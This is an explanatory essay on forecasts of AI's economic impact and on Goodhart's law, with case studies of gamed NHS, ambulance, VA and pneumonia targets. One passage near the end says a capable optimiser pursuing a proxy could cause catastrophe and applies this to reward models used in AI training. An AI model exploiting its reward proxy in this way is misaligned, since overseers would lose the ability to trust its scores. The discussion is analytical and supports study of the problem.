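Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ enormously, even when economists use the same method. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both papers forecast total factor productivity (TFP), the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by multiplying four numbers.

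| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The reasoning is simple. If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and AI makes it 27% cheaper, the economy saves 0.27%. The last input is there because the savings apply to labour. For Acemoglu the product is

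0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

The forecasts differ because Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic about every input, and the differences multiply. Changing only Acemoglu's first input to their 60% would raise his forecast from 0.66% to about 2%.

Both papers appeared before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own, which makes Acemoglu's low inputs harder to defend now. The formula also covers cheaper ways of doing existing work but not new products or scientific discoveries, and it becomes less accurate when the changes are large.

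### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar multiplication but adds unemployment, new investment and workers moving between occupations. It gives three scenarios for the United States. Anthropic, which develops and sells AI, published the paper.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
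| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

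The labour income row matters most for measuring benefit. In the extreme scenario the country is almost a third richer than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn practically the same. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower, and wages in other jobs are 34% higher. A forecast of GDP growth can't show whether most people are better off, because that would depend on who owns the capital and how governments tax it.

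Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say the scenarios are not predictions. They also leave out catastrophic risk, advances in robotics, and the value of AI used at home. Catastrophic risk alone could outweigh the gains. The extra output in the extreme scenario, a third of GDP per person, is about $28,000 a year. At Jones's values, it would take more than three and a half years of that output to make up for a 1% risk of extinction.

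Anthropic lists criticisms from outside economists that it has not yet addressed in the model. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI.

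Coyle objects to the whole approach because these scenarios start from what AI can supply, whereas growth depends on whether people want what it produces, and problems stop driving growth once a technology has solved them. The model already accounts for part of this objection, since spending in it shifts towards the tasks that AI hasn't made cheaper. But it has only one final product, which somebody always buys, so it can't represent a country that becomes very good at producing things few people need. Coyle's argument is a better reason to doubt the 15.4% than to doubt that AI will be useful, since electricity's small share of GDP is a poor measure of how much people would miss it.

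Other economists expect much slower growth, even with very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5% a year. Economists expected 3.5% when asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. That assumption described only what AI could do, so the economists could still expect slow adoption, whereas Anthropic's extreme scenario assumes rapid adoption. Experts in the survey disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

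### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

"AI will greatly benefit humanity by 2030" is too vague to check. A resolvable forecast states a quantity, a place, a date and the source that will settle it. A GDP forecast should also name the release, because statisticians revise the figures for years. Karger and colleagues defined their AI scenarios with similar care. One condition for their slow scenario was that AI could handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

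Forecasts of *benefit* are harder to resolve because they also depend on what would have happened without AI. Even with US GDP figures available in January 2030, nobody will be able to check directly whether AI has raised GDP by 8.3%.

One solution is to forecast the result of a particular study. The benefits office could ask, "Will the randomised trial published by 31 December 2027 find that the phone agent adds at least three correct settlements per hundred claims?" The trial supplies the missing counterfactual. This forecast is narrower than the one the minister wanted, but people can use it to judge how good the forecaster is.

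Policymakers often want a forecast of what will happen *if* they adopt a policy. Suppose a government is considering a retraining programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Suppose also that AI is equally likely to advance rapidly or slowly, and that the programme would cut unemployment by one percentage point either way.

| | Rapid AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the programme | 80% | 20% |
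| Unemployment with the programme | 9% | 4% |
| Unemployment without it | 10% | 5% |

If the government adopts the programme, there is an 80% chance that AI is advancing rapidly, so the best forecast of unemployment is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8%. If it doesn't, the best forecast is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6%. Both forecasts are correct, but the speed of AI progress confounds the comparison between them, so a minister who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that retraining raises unemployment by two points.

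The economists' 3.5% has the same limitation. They forecast it for a world where AI advances rapidly, and such a world may also have more investment or different laws, so subtracting their ordinary forecast doesn't isolate the effect of AI. For policies, Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking directly how much each of six proposals would change GDP and the share of people in the labour force. That is the right question, but nobody can score the answers without a way to estimate the effect afterwards.

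If a government chose at random which towns got a retraining programme first, the difference between the forecasts for those towns and for the others would be a forecast of the programme's effect. This assumes that workers in one group of towns aren't competing for jobs with workers in the other.

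## Predicting what happens when a measure becomes a target

Forecasts like these assume that a measure will mean the same thing next year as it does now. That becomes doubtful once someone's pay depends on the measure. When the ministry ties the benefits office director's bonus to pick-up time, it needs to predict whether shorter pick-up times will still coincide with more pensioners getting their money.

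### Three versions of the same warning

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country chose the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that countries had targeted. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark was half a joke and was based on a few observations rather than a theory.

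Most people know a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audits of British universities. It makes a stronger claim by dropping Goodhart's "tend to". The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that replacing "statistical regularity" with "measure" also lost a lot. Goodhart was describing attempts to steer an economy, whose state nobody can observe directly, by acting on an indicator of it. At the benefits office, pick-up time can still accurately measure how fast someone answers, but it may no longer indicate whether pensioners get their money.

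Campbell's law, proposed by the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to falsify it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The second part goes further than Goodhart's law, because it predicts damage to the service as well as to the number. In one of Campbell's examples, US police were under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes, and burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed.

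These laws lead to different predictions for the office. If only Goodhart's law holds, the ministry will learn less from pick-up times about whether pensioners are getting help, though they may be getting as much help as before. If Campbell's law holds, the help itself will get worse. Neither law predicts how much pressure a particular measure can take, which depends on how that measure fails.

### Four ways a measure can fail

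Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure happens because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for luck. Suppose the ministry compares 100 benefits offices by the share of callers who say their problem is solved, and copies the methods of the top scorer. That office is probably good, but it probably also had an easy month. When the ministry surveys a new group of callers, the office's score will usually fall but stay above average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable, since no measure matches the goal exactly.

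*Extremal* failure happens when pressure pushes a measure beyond the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. In the office's old records, calls lasted between six and 15 minutes, and shorter calls went with faster settlements because well-prepared staff needed less time. The vendor then trains the AI agent until its calls last 90 seconds, which is too short to ask who else lives in the home. The old relationship may fail at that length because analysts fitted a straight line to a relationship that was always curved, or because a different process takes over beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Analysts can look for a bend in the data, where settlements speed up as calls shorten to about six minutes, then stop improving or slow down.

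*Causal* failure happens when someone changes a measure without changing what used to make it informative. The office's records show that claims with every box filled in settle faster, mainly because people with simple circumstances can fill in every box. The office programs the agent to put standard answers in the empty boxes. Every form is now complete, but complicated claims take as long as before, even though nobody has cheated and the forms aren't extreme. An evaluator can recognise this failure when a measure predicts an outcome well but changing the measure doesn't change the outcome. At offices that haven't changed their software, complete forms still identify the easy claims, but a randomised test of the new software would show no faster settlements.

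*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the director who cuts phone lines to protect a bonus a cobra effect, after a possibly invented story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The ministry created that incentive, but people can also exploit a measure when nobody has offered them a reward. If a lettings agency learns that the office fast-tracks callers who mention eviction, it can advise all its tenants to mention it. The usual sign is a change where the rule matters, soon after people learn about it. If engaged tones double in the month after the ministry announces the bonus, and the phone company's records show no rise in the number of people ringing, the ministry should check whether lines have been cut.

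The categories are loose, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that they don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post about an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad. It adds that this category depends on who is acting while the others are more statistical, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that the list is complete. They clearly do overlap, since the director acts out of self-interest, which is adversarial, but does so by changing the pick-up time without improving the service, which is causal. In a reply, Manheim points to later work arguing that failures among several people are the same failures one person can produce, caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. That suggests using the list to ask both how the link broke and whether anyone had a reason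 to break it. The ministry needs both answers, because better data may fix a misunderstood relationship but won't remove a director's reason to cut the lines.

### When errors are ordinary

The mathematics of selection shows how much a ministry can expect to lose from an imperfect measure. Let

*M* = *G* + error

where *M* is an office's measured score, *G* is the goal (how much the office really helps people), and the error is independent of *G*. Suppose that *G* and the error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the correlation between *M* and *G* is ρ. For an office *z* standard deviations above average on *M*,

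expected position on *G* = ρ × *z*

If the correlation is 0.9, an office 2 standard deviations above average on *M* will on average be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 standard deviations above average on *G*. The 0.2 shortfall is regressional failure. A higher score still means a higher expected *G*, however high the score, so the ministry should still pick the top scorer but expect a little less *G* than the score suggests.

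The measure is much less useful for ranking the best offices against each other. The correlation between *M* and *G* is 0.9 among all offices, but about 0.65 among the top 10% on *M* and 0.54 among the top 1%. Offices in such a narrow group have similar scores, so errors account for more of the differences between them. Even so, the top 1% on *M* average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on *G*, close to the 2.7 the ministry would get by selecting on *G* itself. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern *benign*, because the correlation among top scorers falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but their average on *G* keeps rising.

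*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law, since the measure was imperfect before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. This is largely right when errors are normally distributed, because an extra point on *M* goes with the same gain in *G* at the top as in the middle. But selection for luck may have contributed to the breakdown that Goodhart observed. Central banks had chosen the measures of money with the best past records, and some of those records were probably lucky, so the relationships would have weakened somewhat even if nobody had tried to control the money supply.

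### When a few errors are very large

Normally distributed errors are almost never huge. Other kinds are occasionally larger than any real difference between the options, and then the highest scores are the least trustworthy. Suppose the vendor tests 1,000 scripts for the phone agent, with true quality spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each script's score equals its quality, except that a logging fault adds 10 points to ten scripts whose quality averages 5. The correlation between score and quality is about 0.95, higher than in the offices example.

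| Scripts the vendor keeps, by score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Top 500 | 7.5 |
| Top 100 | 9.1 |
| Top 20 | 7.5 |
| Top 10 | 5.0 |

Keeping fewer scripts improves the vendor's results until about 100 are left. Keeping fewer than that makes the results worse, because the ten faulty scores are all at the top. A vendor who keeps only the ten highest-scoring scripts does no better than one who picks ten at random.

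*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a general version. In the central case, the goal *G* has a lowest and a highest possible value, and the error follows a power law, so very large errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. As selection gets stricter, the average of *G* rises, then falls back to what it would be without selection. In the *strong* form of Goodhart's law, the measure *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so further selection does harm. In the *weak* form, the correlation only falls to zero, and further selection achieves nothing. The weak form appears when the error has an exponential distribution, which produces large errors more often than a bell curve but less often than a power law.

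The negative correlation arises because, when errors follow a power law, a script that needs a larger error to clear the bar also overshoots it by more on average. For example, suppose the expected overshoot is half the error needed and the bar is 20 points. A script of quality 10 needs an error of at least 10, and if it clears the bar, it scores 25 on average. A script of quality 0 needs an error of at least 20, so it clears the bar less often, but when it does, it scores 30 on average. Among the scripts that clear the bar, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

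El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb. It can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than

ε = √(1/ρ² − 1)

which is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the goal. At a correlation of 0.9, they calculate that nobody should select more narrowly than about the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995.

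The rule holds only if the goal has a limited range and the error follows a power law and is independent of the goal. With normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang put the rough limit at exp(−1/(2ε²)), which for a correlation of 0.99 is about one candidate in 50 billion. The strong form can also appear much later if the goal has a heavy tail too, meaning that a few options are far better than the rest. In one such example, it appears only when the selected share is about one candidate in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the highest scores are the most reliable.

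Even under its own conditions, the rule seems too strict. A goal spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, which the derivation doesn't apply correctly. With the right variance, a correlation of 0.9 and the tail used in the paper's illustrations, the average of *G* is 0.75 for the top 49% and peaks at about 0.90 for the top 10%. It then falls to 0.78 for the top 1% and 0.63 for the top 0.1%, so the turning point comes at a narrower selection than the rule allows. A high correlation still doesn't show that strict selection is safe, because whether a correlation of 0.9 is misleading depends on the kind of error.

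### When the errors depend on the goal

So far we have assumed that the errors are unrelated to quality, which is often unrealistic. The worse a script is, the more room there is for its rating to be too high. For example, a bad script may leave many callers wrongly believing that their claim is settled, and those callers will rate it highly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. With normal distributions, an extra point on *M* at high scores is worth

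(variance of *G* + *c*) ÷ (variance of *G* + variance of error + 2*c*)

points of *G*, where *c* is the covariance between *G* and the error. If *G* has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, each point is worth 0.8 when the two are independent. It is worth 0.71 when better options also get luckier errors (*c* = 0.25), and a full point when they get unluckier ones (*c* = −0.25). As long as the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes the size of the disappointment but selection keeps helping.

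Dependence can matter much more when errors are heavy-tailed. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the worst options are the most likely to have huge errors. As the ministry raises the score it demands, the average of *G* falls towards its lowest possible value rather than back to the ordinary average. For one error distribution, doubling the required score cuts the average of *G* to a quarter. For another with a lighter tail, it cuts the average to an eighth, which is surprising because lighter tails are safer when errors are independent. The drop is larger because, under a lighter tail, only an exceptionally bad option can produce an error large enough to reach the required score.

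Majka and El-Mhamdi call only this kind of fall *strong*. The power-law case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong is therefore weak by the later paper's definition.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the result can be arbitrarily bad if the goal has no lower limit. In their worst case, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of *G*, yet stricter selection makes *G* fall without limit because the errors have the heaviest tail where *G* is lowest. An evaluator who checked only the average error and its spread would find nothing wrong. This is an extreme, constructed case, and neither paper shows how common such errors are in practice. It is still a good reason to examine the highest scorers individually, because the damage would be among them.

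### Effort that nobody measures

All these results concern a choice among fixed options, but staff change what they do when their pay changes. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used a *multitask model* to explain why tying pay strongly to a measured task can draw effort away from an unmeasured one, even if the measure is accurate and nobody cheats.

A simplified version shows how this works. A caseworker puts effort *x* into answering calls quickly, which the office measures, and effort *y* into checking claims carefully, which it doesn't. The caseworker takes equal pride in both and earns a bonus of *b* for each unit of *x*, so they choose *x* and *y* to maximise

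(1 + *b*)*x* + *y* − ½(*x*² + *y*² + 2*kxy*)

The part after the minus sign is the strain of the work, and *k* is how much the two tasks compete for the same time and attention. The caseworker's best choice is

*x* = (1 − *k* + *b*) ÷ (1 − *k*²)

*y* = (1 − *k* − *kb*) ÷ (1 − *k*²)

When *k* is between 0 and 1, a larger bonus raises *x* and lowers *y*. The table shows the results for *k* = 0.5.

| Bonus | Effort on answering | Effort on checking | Benefit if both are worth the same | Benefit if checking is worth three times as much |
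|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

As the bonus grows, the caseworker works harder and answers calls faster. The bonus harms claimants if a unit of checking is worth more than 1/*k* units of answering, which is two units here. If the tasks don't compete (*k* = 0), the bonus has no effect on checking, and if doing one makes the other easier (*k* is negative), the bonus improves both.

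Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be better than a bonus when important parts of a job are hard to measure, even if other parts are easy to measure. They also suggested giving the easily measured tasks and the hard-to-measure tasks to different people. At the benefits office, one team could earn a bonus for answering phones while another earns a flat salary for checking claims, though each team would know less about the other's cases.

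### Are proxies the problem?

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the danger lies in maximising a proxy without limit. Neth doubts that using a proxy is itself the problem, because people's full values are often too complicated to measure and a proxy at least allows them to make decisions. The paper builds on a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which resources are limited and the proxy includes only some of the things people value. In this model, maximising the proxy drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, because moving resources from an unmeasured feature to a measured one raises the proxy as long as any remain to be moved.

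Maximising a proxy can increase the total value even when it pushes one part of that value to zero. In Neth's example, the total value is *x* + *y*, and resources limit the choices to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Maximising *x* alone as the proxy pushes *y* to zero and *x* to about 4.25. The total value therefore ends at about 4.25 wherever it began, which is an improvement if it began lower.

| Starting point | Value at the start | Value after maximising *x* |
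|---|---|---|
| *x* = 3, *y* = 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| *x* = 2, *y* = 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

A balanced policy would reach a value of about 6.6, so maximising *x* is a poor choice from either starting point. But a country that began at 2 and 2 would still be slightly better off maximising *x* than doing nothing.

Neth therefore looks for conditions under which maximising a proxy must end badly. One such condition, Actual Balance, holds when some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and every achievable situation in which it falls to its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then leave things worse than they are now. The benefits office probably meets this condition, since caseworkers now check claims with some care, and no pick-up time, however short, would make up for not checking claims at all.

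The result describes where maximisation ends but doesn't show how soon things start to get worse. The office might gain for years before it starts to lose, or it might lose from the first day. The model also assumes that whoever maximises the proxy controls everything that matters. A director who can't reassign claim-checking staff can't eliminate checking, however large the bonus.

### When a target stays useful

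The strength of the optimiser matters as much as the quality of the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' law: even with limited information about what people want, there is a proxy that a sufficiently constrained optimiser can pursue and do better than the present, but a sufficiently capable optimiser pursuing the same proxy would cause a catastrophe. The theorem doesn't identify that proxy or show how tight the constraints must be. By this reasoning, the pick-up target is more likely to fail when the vendor's software optimises for it than when the director does. The same concern applies to reward models, the software that scores an AI system's answers during training.

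*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that people need to test a proxy under the pressure it will face. Records from before the bonus can't provide that test, because nobody then had a reason to cut the phone lines. The ministry could instead offer the bonus at randomly chosen offices for six months, then compare correct settlements there with those at the other offices. A six-month trial would still be a weak test of what happens once directors have had five years to find loopholes.

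A target is most likely to stay useful when it meets three conditions. The easiest way to improve the number should be to do the job better. Errors in the measure should be small compared with the real differences between the options, at least among the highest scorers. And the unmeasured work should either not compete with the measured work or matter much less. Pick-up time does badly on the first condition, because cutting phone lines is easier than hiring staff, and on the third, because careful checking matters more to claimants than a quick answer. A target for the number of days until the right payment arrives would do better on both, though it would still put some pressure on staff to settle easy claims first and to discourage people with complicated ones from applying.

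As a simple safeguard, Neth suggests abandoning a target once things start getting worse. The ministry would then need to know only whether the benefit is rising or falling, which is easier than measuring all of it. But even this can be hard to tell. A wrongly refused claim may lead to an eviction a year later, after the director has collected the bonus. And if rents rise in the meantime, evictions may increase even though the target is helping, so the ministry could abandon it by mistake.

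## What happened when hospitals and public services were held to targets

Governments have set targets for hospitals for decades, so researchers can compare the published numbers with what happened to patients. In England, a limit on emergency department waits probably saved lives, even though staff found ways around it. Elsewhere, clerks falsified waiting times to meet a target, and surgeons began to favor healthier patients when their patients' death rates were published.

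### Four hours in the emergency department

From 2001 the UK government gave each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) a public rating of up to three stars. Managers whose organisations did badly on a few key targets risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror". One target required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival.

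Recorded waits fell quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in the department. By spring 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming. National auditors also found evidence that shorter waits had made patients more satisfied.

Some hospitals met the four-hour target in ways that did little for patients. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured their performance. Other hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had.

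The best study of the target found that it reduced deaths, even though this looks like a typical case of Goodhart's law. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, a hospital that missed its weekly target paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

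The researchers had no comparison group, because the target covered all of England and nobody had kept systematic records of waits before it began, so they estimated its effect from the distribution of waiting times. A very large number of patients left just before the four-hour limit, and unusually few left just after it. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to waits shorter than three hours or longer than six hours 40 minutes, then used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in between without the limit. The target seemed to have led a large group of patients to leave before four hours instead of after, shortening their stays by an average of 59 minutes.

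Comparing death rates on either side of the limit would have been misleading. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them into the fourth hour would raise that hour's death rate even if the target did no harm. The researchers therefore calculated the death rate they would expect if the target had changed when people left but not whether they survived:

expected death rate = ρ × (rate among patients who would have left in the fourth hour anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate among patients moved forward)

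Here ρ is the share of fourth-hour patients who would have left then anyway. Suppose ρ is 70% and these patients have a death rate of 2%, while the other 30% would have had a death rate of 4%. The expected rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%. If the actual rate is 2.2%, the target has lowered it by 0.4 percentage points.

| Effect on patients near the limit | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
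| Time in the emergency department | −21 minutes | −8% |
| Chance of admission to hospital | +4.6 percentage points | +12% |
| Inpatient costs over 30 days | +$126 | +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |

About one fewer patient died for every 250 of these patients. The effect shrank over time, and deaths were 3% lower after a year. Doctors also admitted more patients, apparently to meet the time limit, since the extra admissions led to hardly any extra treatment. Gruber and colleagues put the cost at about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming each patient saved lives only one more year. That is just above the range the UK normally accepts.

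Two patterns suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. When the researchers compared 36 groups of diagnoses, patients with more severe conditions had larger cuts in waiting time and larger falls in deaths, but no larger rise in admissions. On days when the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about as much as on other days.

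The main assumption is that patients whom the target moved forward resembled those who still stayed more than four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who came by ambulance. Those moved forward had slightly worse medical histories, which, if it mattered, would make the estimated benefit too small. The study measures only what the deadline added in hospitals that had already acquired extra staff and tracking software because of it. It can't show how many deaths the whole policy prevented or caused after 2004.

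The spike at four hours could have come from false records, so the researchers checked the last digit of each waiting time. Genuine times should end in each digit about equally often, while people who invent times tend to favour some digits. Fewer than 1% of the records looked miscoded. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, which they could easily have avoided by rewriting times.

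Other evidence suggests that long emergency waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than five million patients in England. There was one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after they arrived. This is only a correlation, but it makes the benefit that Gruber and colleagues found more plausible.

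Targets seem to have shortened waits for planned operations too. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had health services similar to England's, but no star ratings or direct penalties for managers. In March 2003, 10% of patients on Scotland's waiting list had waited more than a year, compared with 16% in Wales, 22% in Northern Ireland and almost none in England. Nicholas Timmins, a journalist quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, has "no doubt" that the system worked.

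Bevan and Hood are more cautious, because hospitals supplied the figures and nobody audited them systematically. Spot checks at 41 hospital organisations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. These problems are serious but seem too small to explain the whole difference between England and its neighbours.

### Changing the record instead of the service

In 1996, the NHS had a target for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target achieved little by itself, and in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40% in time. When the target began to count heavily towards star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70% in time.

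Inspectors looked at how ambulance response times were distributed. The number of responses should fall gradually from one minute to the next. At some services it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which suggested that staff had recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as under eight. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" at a third of ambulance services.

Ambulance services could also influence which calls counted toward the target. The share of emergencies they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, more than real differences between places could plausibly explain. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. That might save lives overall, but rural patients would wait longer. Bevan and Hood give no survival figures, so we can't tell how much patients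 gained from the faster responses.

Ambulance times and emergency department times both had a spike just under the limit. Many of the ambulance times were probably false, whereas most of the emergency department times seem to have been real. A spike is a good reason to investigate, but an auditor needs other evidence to tell false records from faster work.

The falsification went much further at the Phoenix hospital system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. The VA aimed to give patients an appointment within 14 days, and it considered waiting times, among other results, when deciding senior managers' awards and pay rises.

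The VA measured waits from the date a patient wanted to be seen, but schedulers entered that date themselves. If a veteran phoned on 1 March, asked for the earliest appointment and got one on 10 June, a scheduler could record a wait of zero days instead of 101 by entering 10 June as the desired date. This resembles Social Security's practice of recording callbacks as zero waits, except that the VA's rules prohibited entering the date this way.

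The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) compared the reported waits for 226 new patients with their files.

| First primary care appointment | Reported | Found in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share waiting more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

At least a quarter of these patients had received some other care from the Phoenix system in the meantime, for instance in its emergency room.

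Other veterans did not appear in the waiting times. The system had about 1,400 people on its official electronic waiting list, but auditors found more than 3,500 others waiting for appointments. Some of their details were on printouts that staff had kept in desk drawers for weeks. One internal report listed 1,138 new patients who had waited an average of 200 days. Only 53 of them were on the official list.

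The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), the final report on Phoenix, describes interviews with 79 staff involved in scheduling. Thirty admitted entering wrong dates that produced false zero-day waits. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits longer than 14 days, or that someone had told them to.

A whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for care. Investigators found 40 people who had died while on the electronic waiting list, but this doesn't show that the wait caused their deaths, since some people on any long list will die. They reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that late care had caused the deaths.

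The inspector general had published 18 reports on VA scheduling and waits since 2005, and the regional director had twice reported that Phoenix was breaking the rules. Yet in 2013 a senior official waived the requirement for hospital directors to certify that they followed the rules. The full scale of the problem emerged only after doctors at Phoenix spoke out and investigators compared the reported waits with patients' files. The VA then removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

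### Treating pneumonia before the diagnosis is clear

Doctors can also meet a target by acting too soon. In 2004 the US government shortened its standard for how soon after arrival pneumonia patients should get their first antibiotics, from eight hours to four. Hospitals' scores became public, and some insurers tied payments to them.

The case for giving antibiotics quickly rested on observational studies in which patients treated early did better, even after researchers adjusted for how ill they were. But Watts and Bryan (2012), in *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria*, note that overcrowding and unusual symptoms can delay treatment. A patient who arrives confused, with no cough, may wait longer because nobody suspects pneumonia, and may also be more likely to die. Early treatment would then be correlated with survival even if treating patients sooner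 made little difference. The doctors who prescribed drugs for irregular heartbeats similarly inferred cause from correlation.

*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia before the four-hour rule with those admitted after it.

| | January to June 2003 | January to June 2005 |
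|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis | 199 | 319 |
| Received antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Final diagnosis was still pneumonia | 75.9% | 58.9% |

The hospital's score improved by 12 percentage points, but deaths did not change significantly. Based on the reported percentages, the number of patients who turned out to have pneumonia rose from about 151 to 188, while the number who didn't have it rose from about 48 to 131, so more people were probably getting antibiotics they didn't need.

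Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, found the same problem at a community hospital. They compared 255 patients from before the four-hour standard with 293 from after it, according to NEJM Clinician. O'Reilly (2008) reports that doctors were 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia under the standard.

National data are more reassuring. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) covers 13,042 emergency visits by adults with breathing problems. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before hospitals' scores became public and 11% afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterwards. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hospitals with higher scores also had shorter waits for all patients.

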